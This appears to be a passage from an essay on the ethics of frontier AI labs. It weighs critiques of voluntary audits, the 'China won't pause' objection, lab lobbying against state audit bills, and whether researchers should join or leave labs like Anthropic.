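Suspicion of the labs goes beyond the legal risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks he puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. Karpf also says that every part of Amodei's plan benefits the company that was then winning the race, and that Anthropic could revise any part that got in its way.

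Karpf is most persuasive about the evaluators who work inside the labs. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can punish banks that refuse. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who earns a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk will eventually apply for one. He expects the arrangement to resemble Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

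The mutual auditor has the same weakness, because it would also depend on the companies it inspects. A levy that a public body collected from all the labs and spent on inspections would help, but only a government could impose one. Karpf gives a good reason not to let companies write the rules or choose their inspectors, but a company can still have a duty to support a rule that it has no right to design. His objection implies that supporting binding law is the most important part of the duty to coordinate, and that voluntary schemes are a stopgap.

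Another objection is that some rivals will never join. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that such fears were overblown. They expected pauses to be too short for China to catch up, export controls to hold Chinese companies back, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage those companies from building frontier models. The third reason no longer holds, now that Chinese labs release models only months behind the best American ones, and the first applies only to short pauses.

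But a partial agreement can still be worthwhile. The American labs could slow down together for less time than their lead, with a clause that releases them all if a lab outside the agreement comes within a set distance of them. The objection also assumes that China would refuse to join, but somebody should ask Beijing first. In 1950 the United States decided to develop the hydrogen bomb without asking Moscow whether both countries could agree not to.

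Sceptics may also object that the duty requires little more than lobbying, which the labs do anyway. Johnson's version is open to this objection, because he says that nobody can specify how much time and effort a person owes to organising. Kahn's version requires more, since reasonable precautions grow with the danger, and a company that fears a catastrophe can't satisfy it with a blog post. A fair test might be whether a lab tries as hard to get a safety agreement as it does to get chips or a data centre permit, for example by sending its chief executive and best lawyers rather than only a policy team.

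### The audit bills

A company's lobbying can also be evidence of whether it wants the agreement. In September 2026, while OpenAI's leaders were warning about the dangers of a race, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would have required outside audits. He wrote that tech companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

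OpenAI responded in the same Axios article that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said that OpenAI was not alone in lacking such a policy. This does not answer Bores, because incident reports cover failures the company already knows about, whereas an auditor looks for problems the company has missed or kept quiet.

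There may be an innocent explanation, such as OpenAI preferring a single national law to many state ones or thinking the bills were badly drafted. It could settle the matter by publishing an audit requirement it would accept. When it signed the White House Accord later that month, it accepted an outside auditor in principle, at least on a voluntary basis. A company held back only by the lack of binding rules ought to prefer binding rules, because they would also constrain its rivals.

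Anthropic has also quarreled with Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI safety. While it was still a bill, Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that its definitions were too broad and that it could bring multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations, endangering smaller companies. Bores replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing for a final training run. Clark also wanted a single national rule. His complaint about definitions may have been fair, but the one about small companies was weak if Bores described the bill correctly. A lab can honestly oppose a bad bill, but its claim to want regulation becomes harder to believe if it objects to every bill that might pass.

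### Whether to work at a lab

Employees also use the argument that a competitor will do it anyway. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving rather than contribute to its race with OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him, according to Axios. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. But he also believed the company was trying its best. The two men seem to have agreed about the danger but disagreed about the company.

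The philosopher Joe Carlsmith conceded in an essay about his decision to join Anthropic that some of the ethics gets complicated. A critic replied that he had overlooked the obvious alternative of opposing the lab from outside and using his talents as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. This alternative applies Johnson's first obligation to one person's career.

Other, stricter critics of safety-minded labs argue that if several gangs are planning to murder Bob, it is wrong to join in on the grounds that you would be more likely to bungle the killing than the others. Defenders answer that a lab doesn't intend anybody's death and is more like a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critics point out that the surgeon needs the patient's consent, and nobody has asked the public for theirs. Defenders also argue that a country with nuclear weapons should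 press for mutual disarmament without disarming alone. This is close to Johnson's view of the commons and has the same condition, that the country really does press for disarmament.

I find neither analogy decisive. The murder comparison leaves out the possibility that the lab makes everybody safer, while the surgeon comparison depends on it. Critics have a stronger argument against the assumption that somebody will certainly build the dangerous system. They compare anyone who assumes this to a general who insists that war is inevitable and so never has to feel responsible for starting one.

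Defenders and critics of labs like Anthropic also disagree about what would happen if one shut down. Defenders expect the other labs to carry on as before. Critics expect that a company giving up billions of dollars for fear of killing everyone would frighten the public and its rivals' staff. No frontier lab has done this. A single engineer is easier to replace, so most of the effect of a resignation would come from what people conclude from it, as Glover said of scientists who refuse weapons work.

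Employees who stay can still do what Johnson and Collins ask by organising with colleagues at other labs, as the signatories of the July letter did. Together they could ask their employers for a conditional commitment with names and dates. They could also write down now what would make them resign, before their shares become valuable enough to affect the answer.
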